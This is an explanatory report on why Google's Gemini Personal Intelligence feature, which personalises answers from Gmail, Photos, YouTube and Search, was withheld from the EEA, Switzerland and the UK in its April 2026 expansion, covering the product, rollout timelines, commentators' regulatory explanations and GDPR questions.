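# Why Gemini's Personal Intelligence Left Out Europe and the UK in April 2026

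## What Personal Intelligence does and how it spread before Europe was left out

Personal Intelligence is an optional feature of Gemini, Google's AI assistant. It lets Gemini tailor its answers using a person's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history, Search history and earlier chats. Google launched it in beta in the United States on 14 January 2026 and extended it to most of the world three months later. Google's product page, *Personal Intelligence*, lists the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria as exceptions.

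The European Economic Area (EEA) is the single market that the EU's 27 member states share with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. EU legislation on the free movement of goods, services, persons and capital applies in all 30 states, according to EFTA, the free-trade association of those three countries and Switzerland. Switzerland is outside the EEA and deals with the EU through bilateral agreements. The UK has been outside the EEA since it left the EU. The European part of Google's list therefore covers three legal systems, and a reason for leaving out one may not apply to the others.

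### One request, step by step

Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who oversees the Gemini app, gives an example in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026). He was standing in line at a tyre shop and didn't know the tyre size for his family's 2019 Honda minivan, so he asked Gemini.

For that to work, the user must already have opted in, because the connections are off by default. The user opens Gemini's settings, taps Personal Intelligence and picks from a list of connected apps, some of which share a switch. A Google help page from March 2026 listed four switches: one for Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive; one for "Search services", which includes Maps and Shopping; and one each for YouTube and Photos. To connect Photos, the user had to turn on Face Groups, which sorts pictures by the people in them, tell Google which face was theirs, and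 let it estimate missing locations. The user also had to be an adult in the US with a personal account, and had to leave on Keep Activity, a setting that saves their Gemini chats.

Before answering a question, Gemini determines whether personal data would improve the answer. Google told users that Gemini would draw on their apps only in those cases, Fortune (2026) reported. According to *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google technical paper (Venkatachary, 2026), general questions get a quick reply, while personal ones take longer and the user may see "Personalizing" on the screen during the wait.

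Tyres for the family car count as personal, so Gemini searches the connected apps. Gemini 3, the model family behind the launch, can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but Venkatachary notes that one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses a technique it calls "context packing", in which the model sends out searches, a retrieval engine finds the relevant items, and only a selection of them goes into the model's working memory. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for the trip, then searches for past restaurant reservations, which the user never mentioned, to infer what the user likes.

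Woodward concedes that any chatbot can find the tyre size, but Gemini also used information from the connected apps. It suggested one option for daily driving and another for all-weather conditions, referring to the family's road trips to Oklahoma, which it had found in Google Photos. It gave ratings and prices for both. When Woodward needed the van's number plate at the shop counter, Gemini read it from a picture in Photos. It also searched Gmail to help identify the van's trim, the exact version of the model.

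In the last step, Google says, Gemini "will try" to reference or explain the information it used, and the user can ask if it doesn't. The user can also correct the answer in the chat, regenerate it without personalisation, or open a temporary chat that uses no personal context.

All of this comes from an executive describing the product when it works well. Neither Woodward nor Venkatachary gives a figure for how often it retrieves the right email or photo.

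### Look-ups, Memories and Personal Intelligence

Gemini could read Gmail well before January 2026. A user could tag @Gmail in a prompt and ask for flight details, and Gemini would fetch them. Woodward's post calls this "basic information retrieval", and users who had already connected their apps kept it after the launch unless they began switching on the new feature. Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer questions* (2026) explains that the older Gemini could fetch individual emails and photos but didn't reason across them.

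Memories is a separate feature that personalises answers using the user's previous conversations with Gemini, and takes nothing from Gmail, Photos or any other app. Google first offered it to paying subscribers in 2025 as "past chats". In late February, 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reported that free users around the world were getting it, although those in the UK had to wait. On 26 March Google announced the new name, which appears as "memories" in its *Release Notes* (2026) and as "memory" elsewhere. The feature also has the opposite default. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* told British users that Memories would be on unless they turned it off.

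Personal Intelligence proper reasons across several apps without the user saying where to look. In the tyre example, a user doing a look-up asks Gemini to find last year's tyre receipt in Gmail and gets it. With Memories, Gemini can take the minivan into account only if the user mentioned it in an earlier chat. With Personal Intelligence, the user asks which tyres to buy, without naming the van or an app, and gets a recommendation based on a receipt, some holiday photos and perhaps an old chat.

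People mix the features up partly because Personal Intelligence uses past chats alongside the connected apps, and one switch turns off both for a single conversation. The settings menu adds to the confusion by using the label "Connected Apps" for both plain look-ups and the newer feature. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the questions and answers published with it, updated in October, still describe the three features separately and reserve Personal Intelligence for "eligible users". So a headline saying that Gemini has become more personal in some country, or that it can search an inbox there, may be accurate but have nothing to do with Personal Intelligence.

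### Privacy and training

Google says Gemini doesn't train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or Google Photos library, but on "limited info" such as the prompts people type and the responses they get. In Woodward's minivan example, Gemini uses the road-trip photos, the picture of the number plate and the emails to produce the reply. The prompt and the reply can go into training after Google has taken steps to filter out or obscure personal data. On this account, Google wants the model to learn how to find a number plate when someone asks for one, not the number itself.

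The word "directly" limits Woodward's statement. Venkatachary's paper, published the same month, has a longer list that adds "summaries, excerpts and inferences used to help answer your prompts", and an excerpt is a piece of the email. PC Gamer found much the same wording in Google's support documents. In a later help page, *About personalization with Connected Apps*, Google says that when an email or file is brief, or particularly relevant to the prompt, the "summary" may be the email or file itself. Google says it reduces the personal information in such material, or applies privacy-preserving techniques, before training on it. Woodward's statement holds for the inbox as a whole, but it is a poor guide to what can happen to a single short email that Gemini uses in an answer.

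Human reviewers also read a subset of chats to judge whether the responses were poor or harmful. Google keeps the reviewed chats, disconnected from the user's account, for up to three years.

Users can't easily get the personalisation without letting Google train on their chats. Turning off Keep Activity stops Google from training on future chats (unless the user sends feedback), but Personal Intelligence doesn't work with that setting off. Temporary chats aren't used for training, but they aren't personalised either. Users can still delete chats afterwards, though this doesn't remove the ones that reviewers have already seen.

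Google tries to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about sensitive subjects such as a user's health, though Gemini will discuss them if the user asks. This limits what Gemini brings up, but it doesn't keep sensitive material out of the data Gemini processes. Google warns on the same help page that what the apps share may relate to race, religion or health. In October 2026, the company said that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and would tell users clearly if that changed.

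Woodward's main privacy argument is that Google already holds the data, so users needn't send anything sensitive elsewhere to get a personal assistant. The argument has some merit, but it also describes a commercial advantage. Fortune noted at the launch that rivals may find it difficult to match what Google holds through its own popular apps. Fortune also pointed to a security risk, since an intruder who gets into a Google account could now reach information that Gemini has gathered from several services at once.

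### Mistakes Google admits

Google was fairly open about the feature's flaws. The best-known is over-personalisation, where the model relies on a fact about the user that is irrelevant to the question. Venkatachary calls it "tunnel vision" and gives the example of a coffee lover who asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Similarly, someone with a marathon coming up might ask what socks to buy and get recommendations only for running socks.

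Other errors come from reading too much into records. In Woodward's example, Gemini assumes that a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course is a golfer, but the parent goes there because their son plays. Venkatachary gives the examples of a receipt for heavy metal tickets that were a present for a brother, and a book the user returned the next day, whose sequel the model then recommends. The model can also miss a divorce or a death and suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It mixes up dates and misidentifies relatives. It doesn't always retain corrections, so a user who has said they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

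Some of these are merely annoying. The golf and ticket cases are a bit different, because the system drew a false conclusion about a person from someone else's interests. An inbox also contains a lot of information about other people, who did not opt in.

### The American rollout, January to March 2026

Google began with a small group "to learn", in Woodward's words. From 14 January, it gave access over about a week to US subscribers of two paid plans, Google AI Pro and Google AI Ultra. The entry in Google's release notes is dated 20 January, within that week. Woodward promised the free tier and other countries access only "over time", so Fortune's report that all users would follow within days seems to be a misreading. Google's paid plans are monthly subscriptions that give subscribers higher usage limits, stronger models and more storage. Google's *Get more out of Gemini* lists the prices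 as of December 2026 as $4.99 for Plus, $19.99 for Pro and from $99.99 for Ultra. Plus was not part of the launch because Google brought it to the US only later that January.

Google next added Personal Intelligence to AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, in an upgrade that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 22 January. This version was narrower than the one in the Gemini app. According to *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, it connected only Gmail and Google Photos, and Google released it as an experiment for Pro and Ultra subscribers who used Search in English in the US. A typical use was shopping for a coat, where AI Mode could take the destination and month from a flight confirmation in Gmail and suggest something windproof for Chicago in March.

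On 17 March Google dropped the requirement to pay for Personal Intelligence. It opened the feature to everyone in the US in AI Mode that day and began a gradual release to free users of the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome, according to Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026). Engadget, in *Google makes Gemini personalization available to free users*, expected the gradual release to start in the coming weeks and other countries to follow, and mentioned no exceptions.

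A footnote in the announcement of a different product gave a hint of the exceptions nine days later. On 26 March Google released tools for importing memories and chat histories from rival assistants into Gemini. The announcement, *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), offered them to "all consumer accounts", with the footnote "Not yet available for EEA/UK/CH users" (CH is Switzerland).

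## Which markets were left out and what reasons were given

Nineteen days after that footnote, on 14 April 2026, Google opened Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app to Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers in most of the world. It also dropped March's requirement that users set Gemini to English, and the international version worked in every language Gemini supports. Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026) reported the launch the same day and listed the EEA, Switzerland and the UK as exceptions. Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide* named the same three and said they were out "for now", without attributing those words to Google.

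Free users had to wait for access, which Google promised "in the next few weeks", as quoted by Android Authority, without giving a date. On 26 May, six weeks later, Google still listed a subscription as a requirement on the British-spelling version of its product page. The American version had no such line in late November, but Americans had been able to use the feature free since March, so the missing line doesn't show when free users elsewhere got access.

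Google also published separate announcements for particular regions. Google (2026) said in its Malaysian announcement that eligible subscribers would get access over the course of the day. Google's *Gemini's Personal Intelligence now in the Arab World* announced the feature for subscribers of the same three plans, and Arab News' *Google launches Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app across Arab region* (2026) dates that launch to 14 April. The Malaysian announcement largely repeats Woodward's January post with local examples. It replaces the tyre shop with a school-holiday trip to Penang, for which Gemini finds the bookings in Gmail and a screenshot of a map to a café in Photos, then suggests somewhere to eat nasi kandar (rice with curries) based on a YouTube video the user watched. It keeps the same privacy assurances, including the argument that Google already holds the data.

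Neither regional announcement mentions the countries Google left out. Google's release notes have no entry for the April expansion, and the next entry after 26 March is the launch of a Mac app on 15 April. The evidence for which countries were excluded therefore comes from Google's product page, one footnote and the press.

### The lists of exceptions

The reports that named three excluded markets were incomplete. On 15 April, Creative Collaboration's *Gemini's smartest feature expands globally, but not everywhere* (2026), a repost of an Android Police article, added South Korea and Nigeria. On 24 April, a footnote in Google's *Gemini Drops* (2026), its regular round-up of Gemini news, added Australia. On 28 April, ustack.app's *Personal Intelligence from Gemini*, a software site's summary of Google's product page, listed the same six markets.

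Every list includes the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. They differ on the other three markets:

| Date in 2026 | Source | South Korea | Australia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Android Authority | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 15 April | Creative Collaboration | Excluded | Not listed | Excluded |
| 24 April | Google, footnote | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 28 April | ustack.app, from Google's product page | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
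| 26 May | Google, product page | Not listed | Not listed | Excluded |
| 28 November | Google, product page | Not listed | Not listed | Excluded |

The published lists of excluded markets differ mostly because they date from different times. In late April, Google excluded six markets from Personal Intelligence, a total of 35 countries because the EEA alone has 30. By late May, it had made the feature available in two of the six. The product page now lists four exceptions and early press coverage listed three, so neither list is complete for April.

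Australia's exclusion is the easiest to confirm, because Google later announced its end. White (2026), in *Big Google Change to Affect Millions as New AI Launches in Australia*, reported for news.com.au that the feature was arriving on 13 May, and quoted Google's statement that "today, we're rolling out this personalised experience in Australia". Impulse Gamer's *Personal Intelligence Lands in Australia* (2026) gives the same date, though it wrongly describes Australia as the first country outside the US to get the feature. So the blogs that listed Australia as excluded in April were right. Android Police's list may have lacked Australia because the reporter missed it, or because Google added it to the exclusions between 15 and 24 April.

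The product page listed South Korea among the excluded markets on 28 April but no longer did by 26 May. Google presumably admitted Korean users between those dates, though its log of Gemini releases has no entry for the change.

Nigeria's status is unclear. Google still listed it as an exception in May and again in November, but TechCabal, a technology outlet that covers Africa, reported on 20 May that Nigerians could already use a feature that answers questions from their email (*Every Google I/O 2026 feature Nigerians can use right now*, 2026). TechCabal wrote that the feature had been "a US-only, paid feature" until Google expanded it at I/O, the company's annual developer conference, to nearly 200 countries and 98 languages with no subscription.

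That description doesn't fit the Gemini app, where Personal Intelligence had expanded outside the US five weeks earlier and had been free to Americans since March. It fits AI Mode, the version in Google Search, somewhat better, although Google had made that free to Americans in March too. TechCabal was most likely describing Search, while Google's product page is about the Gemini app. If so, they can both be right. TechCabal also reported that Nigerians could buy the Ultra plan, so a lack of paid plans can't explain Nigeria's exclusion, at least by then.

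The product page may be out of date. In both May and November, Google promised there that Gemini would draw on more apps "in the coming months". If nobody revised that sentence for half a year, someone may also have forgotten to remove Nigeria. There is less doubt about the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, since all three appear on every list.

Calling the excluded markets "Europe" is imprecise. Serbia and Ukraine are in Europe but outside the EEA, and Google didn't list either as an exception.

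### How Google decides where a user is

Google has published very little about how it determines which country a user is in. Before the expansion, it required users to be "18 or over and in the US". That could mean living in the US, being there at the time, or having an account that Google associates with the country. Google's general help page about connected apps lists country, location, language and device as factors in which apps are available, but doesn't explain how the country is determined. So Google's published rules don't settle whether a Malaysian subscriber would lose Personal Intelligence on a holiday in Spain, or whether a German who moved to Kuala Lumpur would gain it.

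Individual users' reports are weak evidence about which countries were included, because Google released the feature gradually and people in eligible countries could open their settings and not find it. Gemini's access to some data also depended on other settings. In March, it could personalise answers from a user's searches only if Web & App Activity was on, from YouTube only if YouTube History was on, and it could connect to Gmail only if "Smart features in other Google products" was on.

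Google Photos had its own regional limit. Google warned in March that connecting Photos to Gemini "isn't available in all regions", but didn't say which ones. Someone in a country that had Personal Intelligence could therefore still be unable to use it with their photos.

### What Google said about its reasons

Google named the excluded markets but did not explain why it had excluded them. It gave no reason in the footnote of 24 April, on the product page in May or November, or on the help pages. The announcements for Malaysia and the Arab world don't raise the subject. Google's release log has a "Why" line under each new feature, but these lines are about the product's appeal. In January's entry for Personal Intelligence, for example, Google wrote that the best assistants "don't just know the world; they know you".

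The closest thing to an explanation came at the American launch, when Woodward wrote that Google was starting with a limited group in order to learn and would add countries over time. That explains starting with one country much better than it explains why Google opened most of the world on a single day in April and held back 35 countries. If Google had only wanted to limit early users, it could have added just a handful of countries at first.

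Language also doesn't explain why Google left out Europe and the UK. Personal Intelligence worked in English from the start, so Google didn't need to translate it for the UK or Ireland, and by April it worked in all of Gemini's languages.

Google's silence is weak evidence of why it left these markets out. Companies often avoid discussing legal risk in public, but a company with an unfinished product might say just as little. Google describes the feature as "currently rolling out" with exceptions, which leaves room for a change, but it doesn't promise to end the exceptions or give a date for them.

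### What commentators said

Other writers attributed Europe's exclusion mostly to regulation. They cited privacy law, the EU's AI Act, competition law and a pending regulatory review, and some gave several of these reasons. None of the writers below quotes Google, a regulator or a legal document on why this launch left out Europe.

The most common explanation is privacy law, usually meaning the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also covers the rest of the EEA and has a British counterpart. *Gemini Personal Intelligence is available in Australia*, from the Australian consumer technology site CyberShack, attributes the feature's absence from the EU and the UK to "the regulatory environment under GDPR data protection laws". It presents this as fact and gives no source.

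nnewstech's *Gemini "Personal Intelligence" Goes Global*, a blog post, goes a step further and proposes a mechanism: an AI that reads across several apps needs a more complex process for obtaining consent and for deciding how long to keep data. This is plausible, but Personal Intelligence was already off by default and already asked users which apps to connect. Someone who blames consent needs to explain what was wrong with the consent Google was already asking for, and nnewstech doesn't.

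nnewstech also blames the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, without saying which of its rules would cause trouble. Delphi Digital, a research firm that covers cryptocurrency, is a little more specific and points to the act's provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Google was already offering Gemini itself in Europe, however. If the difficulty lay in the rules for general-purpose models, it is hard to see why Google would hold back one feature and not the whole assistant. The AI Act might still matter in some other way, but neither writer identifies one.

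Only Delphi Digital cites competition law. It points to the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest digital platforms, or "gatekeepers", can combine personal data from their main services. This fits Personal Intelligence, whose usefulness depends on combining data from Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. But the DMA doesn't explain why Google also left out Switzerland and the UK, which are outside the EU.

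Delphi Digital's broader argument is the most developed, and it doesn't depend on any law forbidding the product. An assistant that needs constant access to a person's mail, calendar, photos and searches falls under several sets of rules at once. Complying with all of them is expensive, so delaying the launch is easier. On this view, Google made a business decision about costs and might reverse it if the costs fell or European users became valuable enough.

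The evidence for this is thin, though. Delphi Digital's two examples both involve OpenAI, not Google. One is the EU's examination of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, and the other is a health version of ChatGPT that wasn't available in Europe. These suggest a pattern of late or missing launches, but they don't show why Google left these markets out, and the Digital Services Act isn't among the laws Delphi Digital blames. The firm is also promoting a theory that a market split by regulation will increase demand for decentralised AI, the kind that crypto projects build, though it concedes that such AI is well behind on quality. The legal argument may still be right, but it is investment commentary, not reporting on Google.

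The fourth explanation, a pending review, sounds the most like inside information. corsummit (2026), a website that covered the launch, wrote that the European exclusion was "almost certainly a consequence of pending regulatory reviews". The phrase "almost certainly" shows that this is an inference. nnewstech states without hedging that "ongoing regulatory and compliance reviews" were behind all six exclusions. The blogger credits 9to5Google at the end of the post but cites no one for this particular claim.

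Neither writer says who was reviewing what. The phrase could refer to an investigation by a data-protection authority, a consultation that Google had requested, or a review by Google's own lawyers. A regulator would have some control over the launch date if the review was external, but Google would set the date itself if it was internal.

Unlike the other theories, the review theory could apply outside Europe. The GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act are poor explanations for why Google held the feature back from Australia, South Korea and Nigeria, and writers who rely on European law alone mostly don't mention those countries. A quick legal check in each country might explain why Australia waited only a month. But if a privacy review did cause the Australian delay, it didn't visibly change the product. The privacy terms that White reported in May are the ones Google had announced for the US in January.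 Google may simply have planned to launch in Australia next.

Four writers point to regulation. Their agreement would be strong evidence if each had spoken to a different official, but they seem to have drawn the same conclusion from the same list of countries. They may well be right that law played a part. Apart from Nigeria, the markets still excluded in November have strict and similar privacy rules, which is hard to attribute to chance. But this pattern doesn't show which law mattered or how.

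In *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, Simons (2026) reported for Android Authority on 3 December that Google had expanded Tasks, its agent for running errands, to 184 more markets, but not to Europe, "ostensibly due to privacy regulations in the region". Simons hedges with "ostensibly" and cites nobody for the reason. The article quotes Google's Woodward as saying, "We're hoping to enable it for Europe next… stay tuned!" He was talking about Tasks and, in the quoted words, mentions neither privacy law nor Personal Intelligence, so his comment doesn't explain why Personal Intelligence left out Europe in April.

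## What users in the excluded markets received after April 2026

On 29 April, fifteen days after the international launch of Personal Intelligence, Google gave British users Memories, which personalises answers using earlier Gemini chats, and tools for importing data from rival assistants. Users in Germany and the rest of the EEA got the same features at about the same time. Neither group got Personal Intelligence then or in the next seven months.

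### What Memories and the import tools do

Memories uses what the user has told Gemini. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* compares it to ChatGPT's memory and reports that Gemini stores details such as a person's name, job, hobbies or location, and uses them when they seem relevant. In one of Google's British examples, a user has brainstormed ideas for a YouTube channel about Japanese culture. Later the user asks for "new content ideas based on my interests", and Gemini suggests a video of them trying origami or a tea ceremony for the first time.

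With Personal Intelligence, Gemini might have inferred the interest from the user's YouTube history or museum tickets in Gmail, even if the user had never mentioned Japan in a chat.

Memories is on by default, but British users can turn it off in Gemini's settings, under "Personal context" and then "Memory". They can delete old chats separately. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, pointed out that people who never check their settings will have the feature without ever accepting it. Memories is also on by default in Germany.

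In Europe, Google launched Memories, which runs until the user objects, and held back Personal Intelligence, which stays off until the user agrees. That makes it less likely that Google withheld Personal Intelligence because it couldn't get consent right. Google was willing to personalise Gemini for Europeans, so the more likely obstacle is the data from other Google apps that Personal Intelligence adds to Memories. Google may also have shipped the easier feature first.

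The import tools are meant for people who have used another assistant for years and don't want to start again. To import memories, the user copies a prompt from Gemini's settings and pastes it into the other assistant, which summarizes the information it has about them. The user then pastes the summary into Gemini. To import conversations, the user exports them from the other service as a ZIP file and uploads it to Gemini, where they can search and continue the old chats. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* limits uploads to five files a day of up to 5 GB each, and restricts the tools to adults with personal accounts.

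PPC Land noted that Google didn't explain in its British announcement how it processes or keeps an uploaded archive. According to Google's help page, the company saves imported chats in the user's activity and uses them to improve its services, which includes training AI models. Those terms date from 30 April, when the page still listed Europe as excluded, so European users may have got different ones. If the terms were the same, a user in London could give Google several years of ChatGPT conversations, but Gemini still couldn't use that person's inbox to personalise an answer.

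### When each market got them

The UK rollout began on 29 April. Google promised Memories to all UK users "in the coming weeks" and the import tools over the next couple of weeks. On 30 April, its help page still listed imports as unavailable in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, possibly because the tools hadn't reached users yet or because nobody had updated the page.

Google probably launched in Germany and Britain on the same day. For Germany, heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features* reported that the launch was starting immediately. It doesn't give the day, but it refers to Google's developer conference on 19 May as upcoming. Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini ‘Memories’ in Germany and the EEA* says that Google started on a Wednesday, and 29 April was a Wednesday. The German announcement that heise online describes also closely matches the British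 one, down to an example about a comic-book birthday party.

The rest of the EEA most likely followed the German schedule. Particle.news mentions the whole EEA in its headline, and The Decoder describes a launch "in Europe", but neither gives a separate date for France, Norway or any other member.

The date for Switzerland is less clear. heise online and Particle.news refer to the EEA, which doesn't include Switzerland, and The Decoder refers to "Europe", which may or may not. On 30 April, Google named Switzerland, the UK and the EEA among the places without chat import. Leaving Switzerland out would be a little strange, since the feature was ready in German, but none of these sources confirms that Swiss users got it.

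heise online adds that users in the EEA would at first get "a limited version" of personalisation, and doesn't say what was missing. Particle.news takes this to mean that Gemini wouldn't use Gmail, Photos, Search history or YouTube history. But Memories doesn't use those anywhere, so on that reading the phrase only means that the EEA didn't have Personal Intelligence. This is the simplest explanation. The main reason to doubt it is that the UK didn't have Personal Intelligence either, and Google's British announcement has no such caveat. The EEA's version of Memories may have been narrower than Britain's in some way that neither outlet identified.

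### Reports that Personal Intelligence had reached Europe

Around this time, Nokiapoweruser, a phone news site, reported that Google had "officially started rolling out" Personal Intelligence features in Europe. But the Google text it quotes, "Gemini remembers your past chats so that you don't have to repeat yourself", describes Memories. The article also defines Personal Intelligence as a "new memory system" for previous chats and context. It never says that Europeans could now connect Gmail or Photos to personalise their answers, as a real launch would have allowed. On 26 May, Google still listed the EEA, Switzerland and the UK as exceptions.

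Google advertises chat history and connected apps together as Personal Intelligence on its product page, so someone in Europe who saw a new switch for remembering chats could reasonably think that both had arrived. heise online avoided the confusion by calling the German feature "a kind of precursor" to Personal Intelligence and listing what it lacked.

In late August, Thurrott (2026) reported that the full Personal Intelligence feature, including YouTube and Photos, was coming to Gemini Live, the app's spoken mode, for all Live users "around the world", and mentioned no exception for Europe. The phrase most likely meant everyone who could already use Personal Intelligence in the app. Gemini Live could draw on that data only when the user had enabled Personal Intelligence, and Google's product page still excluded Europe and the UK a week later, on 2 September.

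### The full feature from May to December

Google's product page listed the same exceptions in May, on 2 September and in November. The latest confirmed status for all three European markets dates from 28 November.

| Market | Memories | Import tools | Personal Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | From 29 April | Due within a couple of weeks of 29 April | Excluded on 28 November |
| EEA | Probably from 29 April, in a "limited version" | Announced with Memories | Excluded on 28 November |
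| Switzerland | No confirmed date | Excluded on 30 April, no confirmed date since | Excluded on 28 November |

Google's product page may be out of date for Nigeria, but a missed update is less likely for Europe, because 32 countries are involved and Google usually announces launches of this kind. It published a post for British users about Memories, a much smaller feature, and issued a statement when Personal Intelligence reached Australia. Google's release notes also list no European launch up to 29 July, but they are weaker evidence because they omit the April expansion too.

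On 3 December, Simons reported on Tasks and its absence from Europe. He didn't mention a European launch of Personal Intelligence, but this is only indirect evidence that there hadn't been one.

The length of the wait may be a clue to its cause. Sanglaji announced the import tools on 26 March, and Britain began getting them 34 days later. Free users in Britain waited about two months longer for Memories than free users elsewhere. By contrast, Personal Intelligence had been available in most of the world for 228 days by 28 November, and Google had still not given Europe a date. A short legal check or some extra testing could explain a five-week delay, but it is a poor explanation for one of more than seven months.

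The delay looks less unusual if the UK's wait for Gemini's memory feature is counted from 13 February 2025, when, according to PPC Land, Google first offered the feature to paying subscribers. PPC Land says early versions were available in other markets long before the UK launch. By that count, Britain waited more than fourteen months for Memories. A wait of the same length from the American launch of Personal Intelligence in January 2026 would end around the end of March 2027. One precedent is too little for a forecast, but it shows that a long delay needn't mean permanent exclusion.

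### Features built on Personal Intelligence

By autumn 2026, Google had built several other features on Personal Intelligence. Europeans didn't have those either, though two of them were available only in the US.

Google launched Daily Brief on 19 May, but only for adult subscribers in the US. It summarises the user's day using their Gemini chats and connected apps, such as Gmail and Calendar. A "Top of Mind" section covers urgent matters and suggests next steps, and a "Look Ahead" section covers longer-term goals. In August, Google added a spoken version to Gemini Live, which Thurrott reported was also limited to paying users in the US.

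The other is personalised images. A user who connects Google Photos can ask Gemini for a picture of themselves or their family in a new scene or artistic style, without uploading any photos. *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 29 June that the feature was open to most personal accounts in the US. On 2 September, Google's product page still described it as available in the US and mentioned no other country.

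Users in Canada and Malaysia with full access to Personal Intelligence had no Daily Brief that summer, so the exclusion of Europe doesn't explain why users in Germany had none either. The exclusion would matter if Google took these features abroad. Because Daily Brief runs on Personal Intelligence, Google would have to bring Personal Intelligence to Europe first or build a version of Daily Brief that works without it.

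Only part of Gemini Live depends on Personal Intelligence. In May, Google began releasing a version of Live worldwide that can connect to a user's apps and help them catch up on email. In August it added hands-free management of a Gmail inbox, which Thurrott lists separately from Personal Intelligence and also describes as worldwide. In both cases the user asks Gemini to do something with a particular app, much as they could already do by tagging @Gmail in a typed prompt. Europeans may well have received these functions. Thurrott's report states no exception for Europe, but this isn't strong evidence, because the report also doesn't mention Europe's exclusion from Personal Intelligence. Nokiapoweruser quotes Google text that describes Memories as "Coming soon to Live".

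Android Auto, Google's software for car screens, probably doesn't belong on the list of missing features. Google announced Gemini for it in November 2025, two months before Personal Intelligence existed, and drivers could already ask Gemini to look up something in their email. Google's release notes up to the end of July 2026 don't list a version of Personal Intelligence for cars, in Europe or anywhere else.

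### The same request in Paris and Toronto

Suppose two people subscribe to Google AI Pro in July 2026, one in Paris and one in Toronto. Each has a partner, two children and ten years of email and photos in a Google account. Each asks Gemini to plan a week away for the family in August.

A subscriber in Toronto can have personalisation based on both Google apps and past chats. Canada was on none of the lists of excluded markets, and Thurrott reported in April that Pro subscribers were among those getting Personal Intelligence. On 1 July, what appears to be the Canadian edition of Google's product page offered help that drew on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. According to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, the setting for past chats was also extended to all users in Canada. It was on by default, as in Europe.

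If the Torontonian has connected Gmail and Photos, Gemini can search them for relevant details before it answers. Woodward says that when he planned his family's spring break, Gemini used the interests and past trips it found there to avoid tourist traps. It suggested an overnight train journey and specific board games to play on the way. The family in Toronto might get similar suggestions if their inbox contains old rail bookings and their photos show the children playing cards on a train.

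The Parisian can send Gemini the same prompt, but it can use only her earlier chats to personalize the answer. If she asked in June for games to keep two children busy on a long train ride, Gemini may use that chat to suggest a trip by rail. If she has never discussed her family or holidays with it, she'll get suggestions that would suit almost any family of four.

She can supply some of the missing information herself by describing what the children like or uploading a few photos from last summer. If Gmail look-ups work on her account, she can ask Gemini to find last year's hotel booking and plan something in the same style. If she planned earlier holidays with ChatGPT, she can import those conversations once the import tool is available to her. In each case, she has to know which information matters and point Gemini to it. The Torontonian doesn't have to do this, and may get a suggestion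 based on a booking he had forgotten.

For other requests there is little or no difference between them. The Parisian doesn't need Personal Intelligence to find out when her flight leaves, because a Gmail look-up is enough. Neither of them could get a Daily Brief that summer, or a picture of the children as astronauts made from their Google Photos library, because Google offered both features only in the US.

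## What privacy law asks of an assistant that reads email and photos

The GDPR covers what Gemini does with an inbox. It is harder to say whether Google could comply while offering Personal Intelligence on the same terms as elsewhere, mainly because an inbox contains other people's information. Most commentators would blame the GDPR for the feature being available in Toronto but not in Paris. They would argue that Google couldn't comply on those terms, or couldn't be sure of complying, and that Britain and Switzerland have much the same rules. Swiss law differs more than this argument assumes.

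### One holiday request under the GDPR

Suppose Google had let the Parisian connect Gmail and Photos before she asked Gemini to plan a week away with her family. Gemini searches her email for past bookings and her photos for things the children enjoyed. Along the way, it finds a clinic's reminder about her son's asthma and a message from her sister, who is having chemotherapy and hopes to join them.

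If she went through the inbox herself, the GDPR wouldn't apply, because it exempts purely personal or household activity. Google can't use that exemption, because an explanatory note in the regulation, reproduced on gdpr-info.eu as *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, keeps the rules in force for companies that "provide the means" for such activity. The GDPR also defines "processing" broadly. The definition in *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), an edition of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes retrieving and consulting data. So Gemini processes the sister's email even if it opens the message and doesn't use it.

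Google therefore needs a legal basis under Article 6. Three of the six could apply: consent, necessity for a contract with the user, and "legitimate interests". The last lets a company use data without consent when it needs the data for a legitimate purpose, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh that purpose.

The EU's Court of Justice interprets "necessary" strictly, which makes the contract basis harder to rely on than it looks, even though she asked for a holiday plan and Google is supplying one. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court held that personalised content might be useful to Facebook's users but didn't appear necessary for offering them a social network. Google has a better argument than Meta had, because the purpose of this feature is personalisation and she switched it on to get that. Still, Gemini can plan a holiday without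 reading anyone's email, as it already does for users in Paris.

Consent is the safer legal basis for using her own data. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Google's opt-in meets much of this, but under the American settings of March 2026, she couldn't give Gemini access to her calendar without also giving it access to her mail. Google could fix that by giving each its own switch.

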